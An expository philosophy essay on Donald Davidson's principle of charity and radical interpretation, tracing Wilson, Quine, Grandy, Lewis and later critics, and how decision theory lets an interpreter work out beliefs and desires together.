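# Davidson's Triangulation and the Principle of Charity: Must an Agent's Beliefs and Desires Be Largely Correct?

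## Belief, desire and the first principle of charity, 1957–1960

Donald Davidson (1917–2003) was an American philosopher who argued that nobody can have beliefs without being right about a great many things. He developed the argument in essays published from the 1960s until his death, and he extended it to desires and values. He began by asking how one person works out what another thinks, wants and means. He thought that anyone doing this must follow the principle of charity, which in his version requires an interpreter to find the other person mostly consistent and mostly right about their surroundings. Neil Wilson coined the term in 1959 for a way of settling whom a proper name stands for, and W. V. O. Quine, who had known Davidson since Davidson's student days at Harvard, borrowed it in 1960 for the translation of unknown languages. Both claimed much less for charity than Davidson later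 did.

### Reading a stranger

A woman at a window sees a stranger come out of a doorway across the street. He looks up, holds out a hand, steps back, opens an umbrella and sets off again. If a friend asks her what he is doing, she will say that he thinks it is raining and wants to stay dry, even though he has not spoken. People answer such questions easily. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* reports the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's observation that anyone who describes what a person is doing will usually list the person's intentional actions.

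The woman's answer gives a belief and a desire that together explain the action. Davidson later based his account of action on such pairs. He used "pro-attitude" as a general word for wanting, valuing, preferring and other ways of favouring something. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, someone flips a switch because they want the light on and believe that flipping the switch will turn it on.

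The movements alone, however, fit other pairs of belief and desire just as well. Perhaps the stranger wants to get soaked and believes that umbrellas collect rain and pour it over whoever stands beneath. The woman never considers this, and takes for granted that he can tell when it is raining, knows roughly what umbrellas do, and would rather be dry than wet. Without those assumptions, she could credit him with almost any desire by pairing it with a strange enough belief. How much must the stranger have right before she can say what he thinks and wants? And if she must assume he is right about a good deal, does it follow that he is?

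### What a belief or a desire could get right

Philosophers call beliefs and desires propositional attitudes, meaning mental states directed at something that can be true or false. The stranger who believes that it is raining and a farmer who wants it to rain have different attitudes toward the same state of affairs. The content of an attitude is what is believed or desired. A belief's content consists of its truth conditions, which are whatever would have to be so for the belief to be true. The stranger's belief is true if rain is falling on that street at that moment. A belief is correct, in the plainest sense, when it is true. It need not be reasonable, since a lucky guess can be correct.

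Desires do not fit this pattern so neatly. Wanting rain when there is none does not make the farmer mistaken about the weather. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, gave the standard illustration. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose "butter" is on both lists but the man has put margarine in his basket. The detective can fix his mistake by correcting his record, but the shopper's mistake is in what he did, so he has to go back to the shelf rather than rewrite his list. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs, like the detective's record, should match the world, while desires, like the shopping list, are what the world is to be made to match.

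The contrast between belief and desire is hard to state exactly. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, examined an account by the philosopher Michael Smith. He held that a belief tends to disappear when its owner has a perception with the opposite content, whereas a desire tends to survive such a perception and to move its owner to change things. Sobel and Copp found exceptions to both claims. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. A fair-weather fan wants the San Francisco 49ers to win, but loses the desire as soon as the team starts losing. Counting only perceptions that the person accepts as accurate would make the account of belief circular, because accepting a perception as accurate already involves a belief. These objections count against using direction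 of fit to define belief and desire, but Sobel and Copp still agree that a belief can be true, whereas a desire can only be satisfied or unsatisfied.

Satisfaction is a poor candidate for what makes a desire correct. A gambler who wants red may get it by luck, and a bully may get the tears he wants from his victim, but neither outcome shows that the desire was right. A more promising idea is that a desire is correct when its object really is worth wanting. Anscombe's book contains something close to half of this idea. *On Desiring the Desirable* (Bond, 1981) explains that, for Anscombe, a person who wants something must see it "under the aspect of some good". The thing need not be good, but the good that the person sees in it must be one of the many real forms of good. The stranger sees comfort in staying dry, and comfort is a form of good, even if he would do better that morning to run through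 the rain and catch his bus. On this view desires can be mistaken, much as beliefs can. The most persistent objection to Davidson's treatment of desire is that nothing in the world could settle which desires are mistaken.

### Charles and Caesar

Wilson's "Substances without Substrata" (1959) is a paper about metaphysics, not other minds. He wanted to get rid of the notion of an individual that exists apart from all its properties. Along the way he needed to know how a name comes to stand for its bearer, so he asked how somebody would discover the bearer.

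In his example, a man called Charles makes exactly five assertions containing the name "Caesar". An investigator who understands all the other words but knows no Roman history checks, for every individual in the universe, how many of the five assertions would be true if "Caesar" named that individual. The two strongest candidates are Julius Caesar and the husband of Boudica, the queen who led a British revolt against Rome about a century after Caesar's death.

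| What Charles asserts of "Caesar" | If the name stands for Julius Caesar | If it stands for Boudica's husband |
|---|---|---|
| He conquered Gaul | True | False |
| He crossed the Rubicon | True | False |
| His murder took place on the Ides of March | True | False |
| He was addicted to the ablative absolute (a Latin construction) | True | False |
| He was Boudica's husband | False | True |
| Number true | 4 | 1 |

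Wilson's principle of charity is to choose the individual who makes the largest possible number of Charles's statements true. Julius Caesar makes four of them true and a British king makes only one true, so Charles has one false belief about Caesar's marriage rather than four false beliefs about the king. His mistake is about Caesar only because the other four assertions tie the name to Caesar. Davidson later emphasized that error depends on a background of truth in this way.

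The rule does not, however, guarantee that Charles is mostly right, because even the best candidate may make only a few of his assertions true. Suppose that two of his five assertions had been true of one man and the other three each true of a different man. "Caesar" would then name the first man, and most of what Charles said would be false. Wilson went on to treat the name as short for a description, roughly "the one individual of whom most of these things hold". On that reading, "Caesar" would have no bearer in this case.

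Wilson's rule also doesn't require Charles to have good grounds for anything. Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, imagines that Charles memorised eight sentences about Caesar as a boy, half of them true and half false, and has luckily forgotten most of the false ones. The rule would give the same result, because only the truth of the sentences matters, however Charles came by them.

Siantonas also stresses that Wilson describes the search to illustrate a claim about what makes a name stand for one thing rather than another, not as practical advice, since nobody can inspect every individual in the universe. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, reads Wilson in the same way and extends the rule from names to a speaker's whole vocabulary. Simple counting then no longer works, because a single belief can carry endless commitments. Someone who holds that John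 has exactly three dogs is committed to his having more than one, more than two, fewer than four, fewer than five, and so on. Jackman weights commitments instead of counting them. One commitment outweighs another if the speaker, on learning that one of the two was false, would keep the first and give up the second.

Critics have objected that the rule seems to excuse plain mistakes. Suppose a man walking under an air conditioner feels drops on his head and says that it is raining. If "rain" covered drips from air conditioners, his statement would be true, so charity might seem to recommend that reading. Jackman answers that the rule applies to the whole language at once. The man presumably also believes that rain falls from clouds and wets the entire street, and the generous reading of "rain" would make those more important commitments false. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a harder case.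 He argued that people could refer to the logician Kurt Gödel by name even if everything they believed about Gödel were false of him and true of somebody else. If Kripke is right, it is possible to think about a person while being wrong about him in nearly every respect. Jackman believes that the weighted rule can handle such cases too, since it does not simply add up true beliefs. But this defence makes Davidson's conclusion harder to reach, because if a few heavily weighted commitments can outweigh many light ones, an interpretation can satisfy the rule and still leave the speaker with more false beliefs than true ones.

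### Quine's linguist

Wilson's investigator already understood every word but one. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist without that advantage, who must translate a language that has no known relatives and no interpreters. The linguist's only evidence is what happens around the speakers and how they behave. Quine called this task radical translation.

In Quine's example, a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess and tests it by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions, some with rabbits and some without, and noting whether the speaker agrees. The speaker replies "Evet" or "Yok", and the linguist does not know which means yes. One test is to repeat the speaker's own remarks back to him, since people generally assent to what they have just said. If "Evet" is the usual response, it probably means yes. The linguist can then check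 whether speakers assent to "Gavagai?" in the conditions in which an English speaker would assent to "Rabbit?". Because a convincing fake rabbit would prompt the same answer, Quine described those conditions as patterns of stimulation at the sense organs rather than as rabbits, a choice Davidson later rejected.

A perfect match still leaves the meaning of the word open. "Gavagai" might apply to rabbits, to brief stages in a rabbit's life, to attached parts of a rabbit, or to the single scattered object that all rabbits make up together. Pointing doesn't settle the question, since anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a stage of one and to several of its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after translating "same", and the linguist can keep any of the rival readings by adjusting that translation. Quine's example therefore shows a limit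 of charity, because every one of these translations makes the speaker right whenever a rabbit is in view, and the linguist cannot choose among them by trying to make the speaker right.

Quine introduced charity when he discussed words such as "not" and "and". A word means "not" if adding it to a short sentence turns assent into dissent and dissent into assent. A word means "and" if speakers accept the combined sentence just when they accept both parts. If a traveller reports that a people accept sentences of the form "p and not p", then by Quine's tests the traveller has mistranslated something, because the words translated as "and" and "not" cannot both pass. English speakers interpret each other in the same way. When someone answers a question with "Yes and no", listeners assume that the speaker is taking the question in two senses rather than contradicting himself. Quine's general maxim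 was that "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation", and he cited Wilson's principle in a footnote.

Quine's maxim is more modest than Wilson's principle, because it tells the linguist to avoid attributing absurdities, not to attribute as many truths as possible. It allows a translation on which the villagers hold a thoroughly mistaken theory of the stars. Siantonas compares the maxim with David Hume's argument about miracles, in which a false report is always more probable than the miracle. Likewise, the linguist should think a slip in a difficult translation more likely than a whole community's constant blundering over simple logic. Jackman draws a sharper contrast with Wilson. For him, Wilson's principle is part of an account of what fixes the meanings of words, whereas Quine's maxim is a useful guide for someone investigating meanings.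 That seems right about rabbits and the weather, but less clearly right about logic. There, apart from muddles over long sentences, Quine's tests for "and" and "not" make a widespread error impossible to describe, not just improbable. Jackman himself notes that ten years later, in *Philosophy of Logic*, Quine treated the point about logic as more than a rule of thumb.

### Assuming, agreeing and being right

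Discussions of charity often fail to distinguish three claims. One, a claim about procedure, is that an interpreter must assume that the other person is correct about most plain matters. Quine's maxim supports a cautious version of this claim, and the woman at the window follows it when she assumes that the stranger recognizes rain when he feels it. The assumption might be indispensable to interpreters and still be false, just as a fair trial may require a court to presume that a guilty defendant is innocent.

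Another claim is that an interpreter must find agreement. Interpreters can check other people's beliefs only against their own, so in practice they count other people right when those people share their view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Davidson's charity as advice to optimise agreement and to treat speakers as holding beliefs that are true, at least in the interpreter's view. But two people can agree and both be wrong. If somebody has put a lifelike wooden rabbit in the grass, the villager will say "Gavagai", the linguist will write "Rabbit", and both will wrongly believe they have seen a rabbit.

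The boldest claim is that the agent must be largely correct, meaning right in most of the plainest cases, whether or not anybody interprets the agent. It does not follow from an interpreter's need to assume correctness or find agreement. To support it, a philosopher has to say what gives beliefs their content and show that this also makes most of the simplest ones true. Wilson came nearest to such an argument, because his rule concerned what ties a name to its bearer and not just how to identify the bearer, but he applied it only to names.

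All three claims have counterparts for desire. The woman assumes that the stranger wants something sensible. She also finds that he wants what she would want in his place. Whether staying dry is worth wanting is a separate question and harder to check. If she doubts that he is right about the rain, she can put her hand out of the window, but it is not obvious how she could find out whether he is right to mind getting wet.

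## Radical interpretation and the case against massive error, 1967–1983

Wilson's rule was about a single name, whereas Davidson wanted an account of a whole language and its speakers' beliefs. By 1983, his work on meaning had led him to conclude that most of what anybody believes must be true.

### A theory for every sentence

German speakers constantly understand sentences they have never heard before. In "Truth and Meaning" (1967), Davidson reasoned that a language has infinitely many sentences but its speakers have finite minds, so the meaning of each sentence must depend on a limited stock of words and ways of combining them. He proposed to describe a language with a theory that gives the conditions under which each of its sentences is true. A theory for German would include the statement that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The theory derives the truth conditions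 of longer sentences from those of shorter ones. For example, anyone who knows the truth conditions for "Es regnet" (it is raining) and "Es ist kalt" (it is cold), and knows that a sentence formed by joining two others with "und" is true exactly when both are true, can work out when "Es regnet und es ist kalt" is true.

Davidson took the form of the theory from the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown in 1933 how to define truth for formal languages. Tarski assumed that the right-hand side of each line translates the sentence on the left. Davidson could not assume this, because translation was what he wanted to explain. Eelink (2014) explains in *Davidson on belief, truth, and the sceptic* that Davidson instead took truth as already understood and used it to explain meaning. This left him with lines such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green", which is correct,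 since snow is white and grass is green, but useless as a guide to German. Davidson's answer was to test the theory as a whole. "Schnee" also occurs in "Das ist Schnee", which German speakers accept in front of snow and reject in front of a lawn, so a theory that connects "Schnee" with grass will go wrong there.

### Kurt and the rain

"Radical Interpretation" (1973) asks how an interpreter could find out that such a theory fits a speaker without first knowing what the speaker means, believes or wants. Davidson needed evidence that does not presuppose this knowledge. He chose the attitude of holding a sentence true, because an interpreter who does not know what a sentence means can often still tell that a speaker accepts it. (From 1980 he used preferences between sentences instead.) The interpreter records which sentences the speaker holds true, when, and what is happening nearby.

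In his example, a man called Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, when it is raining near him. Similar records for Kurt and his neighbours support the generalisation that these people hold "Es regnet" true exactly when it is raining near them. That generalisation supports a line of the theory: "Es regnet", spoken by a person at a time, is true if and only if it is raining near that person at that time. The line has to mention the person and the time because the same words can be true in Hamburg on Saturday and false in Munich on Sunday.

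The last step, from a generalisation about what people accept to a theory about what is true, is difficult because Kurt's acceptance of "Es regnet" depends on both what the sentence means and what he believes. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, quotes Davidson's description of this acceptance as a "vector of two forces". Kurt will accept the sentence if he means by it that it is raining and believes that it is raining. But he will also accept it if he means that it is snowing and mistakenly believes, during a downpour, that it is snowing. The interpreter could work out his meanings from his beliefs, or his beliefs from his meanings, but she starts with neither. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson concluded that she must work out both together.

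Following the principle of charity, the interpreter begins by assuming that Kurt, the speaker, is mostly right about obvious matters such as the weather. She uses these provisional assumptions about his beliefs to work out what his words mean. She can then go back and find out where he is mistaken.

Suppose that she watches Kurt for five days and compares two readings of "Es regnet".

| Day | What is happening near Kurt | Does Kurt hold "Es regnet" true? | If it means that it is raining | If it means that water is falling |
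|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday | Rain, in full view | Yes | He is right | He is right |
| Sunday | Dry, with a clear sky | No, he rejects it | He is right | He is right |
| Monday | No rain, but a sprinkler is hitting the window behind a drawn curtain | Yes | He is wrong | He is right |
| Tuesday | No rain, and the sprinkler is in full view | No, he rejects it | He is right | He is wrong |
| Wednesday | Drizzle, while Kurt is in a windowless cellar | No, he rejects it | He is wrong | He is wrong |

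Each reading makes Kurt wrong twice, so counting errors does not decide between them. The interpreter should still prefer "it is raining", because she can explain both errors on that reading. The curtain misled him on Monday, and he could not see out on Wednesday. The other reading has him looking straight at falling water on Tuesday and denying that water is falling. Davidson asked for the best overall fit and never expected generalisations about Kurt to hold without exception. An error with an obvious cause does little damage to the fit.

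The interpreter first looks for logical words, using tests like Quine's for "not" and "and", and also tries to find a word for "every". Next she turns to sentences whose acceptance changes with the surroundings, such as "Es regnet". Last come sentences that Kurt accepts or rejects whatever is going on around him, such as those about bachelors or the distant past, which she interprets through their connections with sentences she already understands. At each stage she may have to revise earlier results.

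### Coherence and correspondence

In later essays Davidson divided the charity used in this procedure into two principles. The principle of coherence requires the interpreter to find a speaker's attitudes largely consistent with one another and his actions largely reasonable in light of them. The principle of correspondence requires her to find him responding to the same features of the world that she would respond to in his place, and so mostly right about them.

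Ludwig thinks that the two need different defences. The defence of coherence comes from reflecting on what an agent is. If somebody steps on the brakes, and an observer can find no beliefs and desires that would make this reasonable, the observer has no ground for calling the movement an action. Ludwig adds that as we imagine a creature with less and less overall coherence, it becomes less clear that the creature has attitudes at all. People do reason badly. In a well-known experiment, subjects see four cards marked E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and are asked which cards they must turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an odd number on its other side. Many choose E and 5, when they should choose E and 4. But the experimenters can call this a mistake only because they assume that the subjects understood the instructions and were trying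 to follow them.

None of this shows that a coherent person must be right about the world. Ludwig mentions Descartes's evil demon, who deceives a perfect reasoner about everything around him. The principle of correspondence would rule this out, so Davidson's conclusion depends on it. At different times he took it to require that the speaker agree with the interpreter, that the sentences the speaker accepts be true, or that the speaker's beliefs about his environment be true. Ludwig argues that only the last version solves the interpreter's problem. If Kurt's beliefs about his surroundings are mostly true, whatever regularly accompanies a belief is a good guide to what the belief is about.

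### Why error needs company

The argument against massive error also uses holism, the view that an attitude has its content only as part of a large network of others. Nobody could believe that there is a gun in the desk drawer while having no other beliefs about guns, desks or drawers. Ludwig says this requires believing, among other things, that guns are artefacts and fire bullets, that desks are solid, and that drawers open and have space inside. If someone lacks too many of these beliefs, it becomes unclear whether they are thinking about a gun.

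The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection to holism from the philosopher Michael Dummett, who said that if understanding any part of a language required understanding all of it, children could never learn a language bit by bit, as they plainly do. Another worry is that two people whose networks of beliefs differ anywhere could never share a belief. Davidson's argument needs only a weaker holism. A child can have a rough idea of a gun with a few of the surrounding beliefs and get a better one later, and two people can both believe that the drawer contains a gun if their networks overlap enough. It remains vague how much overlap is enough and how much truth the argument can guarantee.

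The argument that Davidson put together between 1973 and 1983 has three premises.

1. A belief has its content only through its connections with many other beliefs.
2. A person can be wrong about a thing only if many of the person's other beliefs about it are true, since otherwise nothing makes the mistake a mistake about that thing.
3. The content of a plain sentence, such as "It is raining", depends on the conditions that regularly cause the speaker to hold it true.
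4. Therefore most of the plain sentences that a speaker holds true are true, and so are most of the beliefs that they express. Errors occur against this background and can never take over the whole of it.

Davidson illustrated the second premise in "Thought and Talk" (1975) with the common claim that some of the ancients believed the earth was flat. The earth is, among other things, a large, cool, solid body circling a very hot star, and Davidson asked whether we can be certain that an ancient who believed none of this had a belief about the earth. The example is less persuasive than Davidson needed, because an ancient farmer also believed that the thing was under his feet and that barley grew in it, and those beliefs seem to be enough to make the belief about the earth, though the example does show that the supporting truths can be very ordinary.

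The first two premises do not establish the conclusion without the causal premise. Many of the beliefs that holism requires are general truths that anyone with the relevant concepts must accept. Ludwig's examples are that red is a colour and that extended things take up space. The demon's victim could believe all of these and still be wrong about every object in his room. The second premise requires some true beliefs about particular things, but Kripke's example of Gödel, if it works, shows that a person can think of somebody while getting almost nothing right about him. Only the causal premise connects Kurt's beliefs with the actual weather. If "Es regnet" gets its content from the rain that usually prompts Kurt to accept it, then he is right on those occasions.

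That premise, though, is incomplete. Over a lifetime, Kurt may accept "Es regnet" in response to real rain, a recording of rain and a hidden sprinkler. If the sentence applied to everything that prompted him to accept it, he could never be wrong about it. Something must distinguish the rain from the other causes if the sentence applies only to rain. In the 1973 procedure, the interpreter makes this distinction using her sense of which causes are normal and which are misleading. Davidson later assigned this role to a second creature who responds to the same things.

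The premise also leaves room for massive error late in life. If kidnappers seized Kurt tonight and connected his brain to a computer that fed him false experiences, "Es regnet" would still mean that it is raining, because decades of rain gave it that meaning. But from tomorrow, nearly everything he believed about his immediate surroundings would be false. He would still be right about his childhood, what rain is like and much else. A person connected to the computer from birth is the harder case. By Davidson's reasoning, that person's plain beliefs would be about whatever in the computer regularly caused them, and would mostly be true of it.

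Colin McGinn took consequences of this kind to refute charity. In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn (1986) argues that if interpretation were charitable by its nature, traditional doubts about the external world and other minds would not arise. Since they obviously do, he concludes that charity must be wrong. Davidson readily accepted the first premise. In a passage from his "Afterthoughts" (1987) that Eelink quotes, he denied that he had set out to refute the sceptic, but said that anyone who accepts his account of communication "can tell the sceptic to get lost". McGinn's argument should therefore persuade only readers who are more confident that the sceptic's doubt makes sense than that plain beliefs are about their regular causes.

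### The omniscient interpreter

In the 1970s, Davidson usually described charity as a way of finding agreement, and the causal premise was not yet prominent. But agreement does not guarantee truth, as the wooden rabbit example showed, and the method allows Kurt and his interpreter to share many mistakes.

In *The Method of Truth in Metaphysics* (1977), Davidson tried to close the gap by imagining an interpreter who makes no mistakes. It does not seem absurd to suppose that someone knows everything about the world except what Kurt means and believes. In the 1983 version of the argument, in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge", this interpreter also knows what does and would cause Kurt to accept any of his sentences. The omniscient interpreter has to use the same method as everyone else, so he too must interpret Kurt as agreeing with him about most plain matters. Since everything the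 interpreter believes is true, the beliefs they share are true, and Kurt is mostly right.

Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton replied in "Davidson's Theism?" (1985) that the argument works only if an omniscient interpreter actually exists. If one is merely possible, the argument shows at most that Kurt's beliefs would be mostly true if the interpreter existed, not that they are mostly true. Similarly, the mere possibility of an infallible auditor does not make a company's accounts accurate.

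Davidson could answer that an onlooker would change nothing. Kurt's beliefs depend on Kurt and his surroundings, so if they would be mostly true with a silent observer in the next room, they are mostly true without one. This answer has some force, but it also assumes that the omniscient interpreter would interpret Kurt correctly. If Kurt were wrong about nearly everything, an interpreter who assumed he was right would misunderstand him, however much the interpreter knew about the world. The thought experiment therefore presupposes that charity leads to the correct interpretation, which is what Davidson had to prove.

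Davidson's reason for the assumption was that language is public by nature. Words are for communicating, so others must be able to discover what a speaker means from evidence that anyone can observe. Ludwig accepts this but argues that it is too weak to support the assumption. Language can serve communication as long as people with similar beliefs about the environment could understand the speaker. Davidson needs the much stronger claim that any possible speaker could interpret any other, in any circumstances, from public evidence alone. A community whose members shared the same massive errors could talk to each other, yet an omniscient visitor might never work out what they meant. Ludwig compares Davidson's position to an attempt to prove that nature is uniform from the fact that people can learn about the future from the past. Such learning requires uniformity, but nobody can show that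 it succeeds without assuming uniformity.

Neither publicity nor the omniscient interpreter, then, lets Davidson infer truth from agreement. The causal premise does better because it concerns what gives a belief its content, not what an interpreter has to assume. The omniscient interpreter adds nothing to Davidson's argument, whether or not the causal premise is true.

### Grandy and Lewis on understandable error

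The American philosopher Richard Grandy, in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973), suggested that interpreters should follow a principle of humanity rather than maximise truth. The principle tells an interpreter to find in other people a pattern of relations among beliefs, desires and the world as much like her own as possible. Roughly, she should credit them with what she would have believed and wanted in their place. In Grandy's example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man at the party who has a martini is in the garden, where Paul cannot see him, and he happens to be a philosopher. An interpreter who maximised truth would take Paul to be speaking about the man in the garden. But Paul has no idea that this man is there, and anyone would take him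 to have made a natural mistake about the man in front of him.

The principle of humanity explains the choice between the two readings of "Es regnet" better than counting truths does, and Davidson's allowance for explicable error brings him close to Grandy. But charity and humanity differ over massive error. Under humanity, an interpreter who thinks she would have been badly wrong in someone's position should take that person to be badly wrong. On this principle, a people who had seen the sky only through a faulty telescope would have many false but understandable beliefs about it.

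David Lewis reached a similar position from a different starting point. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, notes that Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974) began as a response to Davidson. Its subject is Karl, and its interpreter knows every physical fact about him: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the masses and charges of his particles, and his whole physical history. From these facts she has to work out what Karl believes and desires and what his words mean. Lewis did not intend this as advice to investigators. He was asking how the physical facts about a person determine the facts about the person's mind, and the all-knowing interpreter is a way of making the question vivid. (David Chalmers has since adapted Lewis's approach to language models.)

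Lewis listed six principles that a solution should satisfy as nearly as possible.

| Principle | What it requires of an interpretation of Karl |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes what he ought to believe and desires what he ought to desire |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way his body moves |
| Truthfulness | He tries to use a sentence only when it is true, and expects the same of others |
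| Generativity | A finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the truth conditions of his sentences |
| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally reveals what he believes |
| Triangle | His attitudes are the same whether one states them in his language or in the interpreter's |

Lewis applied charity to desires as well as beliefs. He admitted that interpreters must judge what Karl ought to believe or want by their own opinions, since they have no others to use. He rejected the crude version of charity, on which Karl shares the interpreter's beliefs, because misleading evidence should lead Karl into the same errors it would produce in anyone. In Lewis's improved version, Karl and the interpreter must each form beliefs from their own evidence by a common method, and their desires must follow from those beliefs and a common set of basic values. The match need only be approximate,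 since training may have taught Karl to like raw eel. This version allows Karl to be wrong about most things if his evidence has been bad enough.

Lewis also doubted that Davidson's method would work. He thought it relied too heavily on language as a display of belief and neglected what people reveal by their other behaviour. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from everything Karl does and the evidence Karl has had, and then the meanings of Karl's words. The woman at the window does something similar when she interprets a stranger who has not spoken.

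In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis revised his account to say that the correct interpretation of Karl comes from the scheme that works best for Karl's kind in general, even if it fits Karl himself badly. He compared Karl to a defective pocket calculator. A state that stores a certain number in a certain register in other calculators of that model also stores it in the defective one, even though the state does not play its usual role there. Similarly, Karl could be in the state that in human beings is the belief that one is a fool, even if nothing he does fits that belief. Lewis insisted that such exceptions must be rare. If this account is right, an argument about what fixes content can show at most that the members of a kind are generally right, and an unlucky individual might not be.

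### The priest and the deacon

Davidson, Grandy and Lewis disagree about which norms an interpreter should follow, but all think that some such norms help determine what people believe. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, denies this. He imagines a priest and a deacon discussing a parishioner who attends mass every Sunday and professes the creed, but has said at Bible study that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". The two men agree about everything she does, thinks and feels. The deacon goes by what she has said and concludes that she does not believe in the resurrection. The priest regards participation in church life as the surest sign of faith and concludes that she does believe in it.

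On Curry's reading of Davidson, the priest and the deacon cannot both be right about what the woman believes, because the interpretation that makes best sense of her determines this. Davidson did allow some slack between interpretations, which he compared to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but that kind of difference could not change whether she believes in the resurrection. Curry thinks both men could be right because each has his own model of how a person with that belief lives. She fits the priest's model but not the deacon's, so she believes in the resurrection relative to the first but not the second. Curry cites research suggesting that people in different cultures and social groups learn to attribute beliefs in different ways, and that they do so for many purposes, including predicting, judging and regulating each other. He sees no reason why making sense of a person should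 be the purpose that determines what that person believes.

His evidence shows real variety, but mostly in cases like the parishioner's, where a person's words and actions suggest different beliefs. The priest and the deacon agree that she believes she is in a church and that the man at the altar is speaking. Curry himself expects most interpreters to differ only slightly, because evolution and social pressures make people's models of belief alike. Davidson would say that without this much common ground the two men could not be attributing beliefs to her at all. To refute Davidson, Curry would need someone who attributes beliefs accurately without treating the believer as even roughly consistent or right about her surroundings, and neither clergyman does that. Even if Curry is right about norms, the causal premise may still hold, because a belief could be about its regular cause whatever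 purposes interpreters have. Its defenders would still have to explain, without appealing to an interpreter's good sense, why Kurt's belief is about the rain and not about everything else that has ever made him think it was raining.

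## Working out beliefs and desires together, 1980–1986

Davidson's 1973 procedure let an interpreter find out what Kurt believed, such as that it was raining, but not what he wanted. Davidson added desire in "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action" (1980) and "Expressing Evaluations" (1984), both of which appear in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson, 2004). He had come to think that his earlier evidence, the sentences Kurt holds true, was not enough. Kurt believes some things more firmly than others, and the interpreter needs to know how firmly, because she works out what many of his sentences mean from what he counts as evidence for them. She also cannot tell that he holds a sentence true without assuming a good deal about his purposes, since people say "It is foggy" to inform someone, but also to tease them or tell a story.

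### From the laboratory to the interpreter

Davidson took his model from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, which he knew at first hand. Harnay and Rème (2017), in *Davidson: Decision and Interpretation*, describe the experiments he ran at Stanford in the 1950s with Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel. The three men offered people gambles to test whether people choose as if they weighted the value of each outcome by its probability. A run of wins made the subjects optimistic, and some grew attached to particular nonsense syllables on the dice. The experimenters could deal with such problems by changing the dice and paying out later.

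They had no such remedy for the wording effect. In 1954 the psychologist Ward Edwards offered people bets on a coin, such as winning $2 on heads and losing $1 on tails, and tested whether they chose differently when he mentioned the loss first. By 1974 Davidson had concluded from this work that, in general, an experimenter has to describe the options in words and cannot assume that the words mean the same to the subject. So nobody can use decision theory to discover what people want without first interpreting what they say, which requires some idea of what they believe and want.

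### Two mountains

Davidson illustrates the theory with a climber who wants to see into the next valley. K1 is easier to climb than K2, but only K2 is certain to have a view of the valley from the top. The climber would most like to climb K1 and see the valley, and would least like to climb K1 and not see it. Climbing K2 falls exactly halfway between these in the climber's preferences, so the three outcomes can have the values 1, 0 and 0.5.

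If the climber thinks the probability of a view from K1 is p, then K1 is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, or p. K2 is worth 0.5 whatever happens. So a climber who sets out for K1 must think a view more likely than not, and one who sets out for K2 must think it less likely than not. If a new path made K2 easier, so that it was worth 0.7, a climber who still chose K1 would have to put the chance of a view above 70 per cent. Davidson calls desire more basic than belief in the sense that anyone who knows enough about what a person wants can work out what that person believes, but not the other way round.

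An observer who does not know the values learns much less. Someone who chooses K2 may doubt that K1 has a view, or may enjoy a hard climb. The choice results from both belief and desire, just as Kurt's acceptance of "Es regnet" results from both belief and meaning.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, showed in "Truth and Probability" (1926) how to separate beliefs from desires. Suppose a woman would rather win a horse than a goat, and an experimenter offers her a choice between two bets. One gives her the horse if a coin lands heads and the goat if it lands tails, and the other swaps the prizes. If she does not care which bet she gets, she must think heads and tails equally likely, since otherwise she would prefer the bet that gives her the horse on the likelier outcome.

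The experimenter can now use the coin to measure her desires. Let the goat count as 0 and the horse as 100. If she is indifferent between a cow for certain and a toss for the horse or the goat, the cow is worth 50 to her. If she is indifferent between a calf for certain and a toss for the cow or the goat, the calf is worth 25. Now suppose she is indifferent between the calf and a bet that pays a horse if it rains tomorrow and a goat if it does not. Then she thinks the chance of rain is 25 per cent. The experimenter has measured a belief without asking her how strongly she believes or wants anything. The method requires that she not care about the coin or the rain for their own sake, and that the prizes not affect her view of the chances.

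Ramsey's method, which relies on bets, is no use to an interpreter who has just met Kurt. A bet connects an event with a prize, and she cannot tell whether Kurt has grasped the connection until she can talk to him. According to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Davidson rejected Ramsey's method because the interpreter would have to understand the agent's language before she could begin.

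### Preferring a sentence true

Davidson turned instead to the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) does without bets like Ramsey's. Jeffrey gave every proposition a desirability, roughly a measure of how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. A proposition's desirability is the average of the desirabilities of the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a man is considering staking a dollar that the next card will be a club. If staking the dollar and winning is worth 4 to him, staking it and losing is worth −1, and he thinks he has one chance in four of winning, then the desirability of staking the dollar is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × (−1), or 0.25.

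Jeffrey's theory is about propositions, but an interpreter who knew which propositions Kurt preferred would already know what his words meant. Davidson therefore replaced the propositions with Kurt's own sentences. The interpreter's evidence is that Kurt would rather have one sentence true than another, which she can know without knowing what either sentence means.

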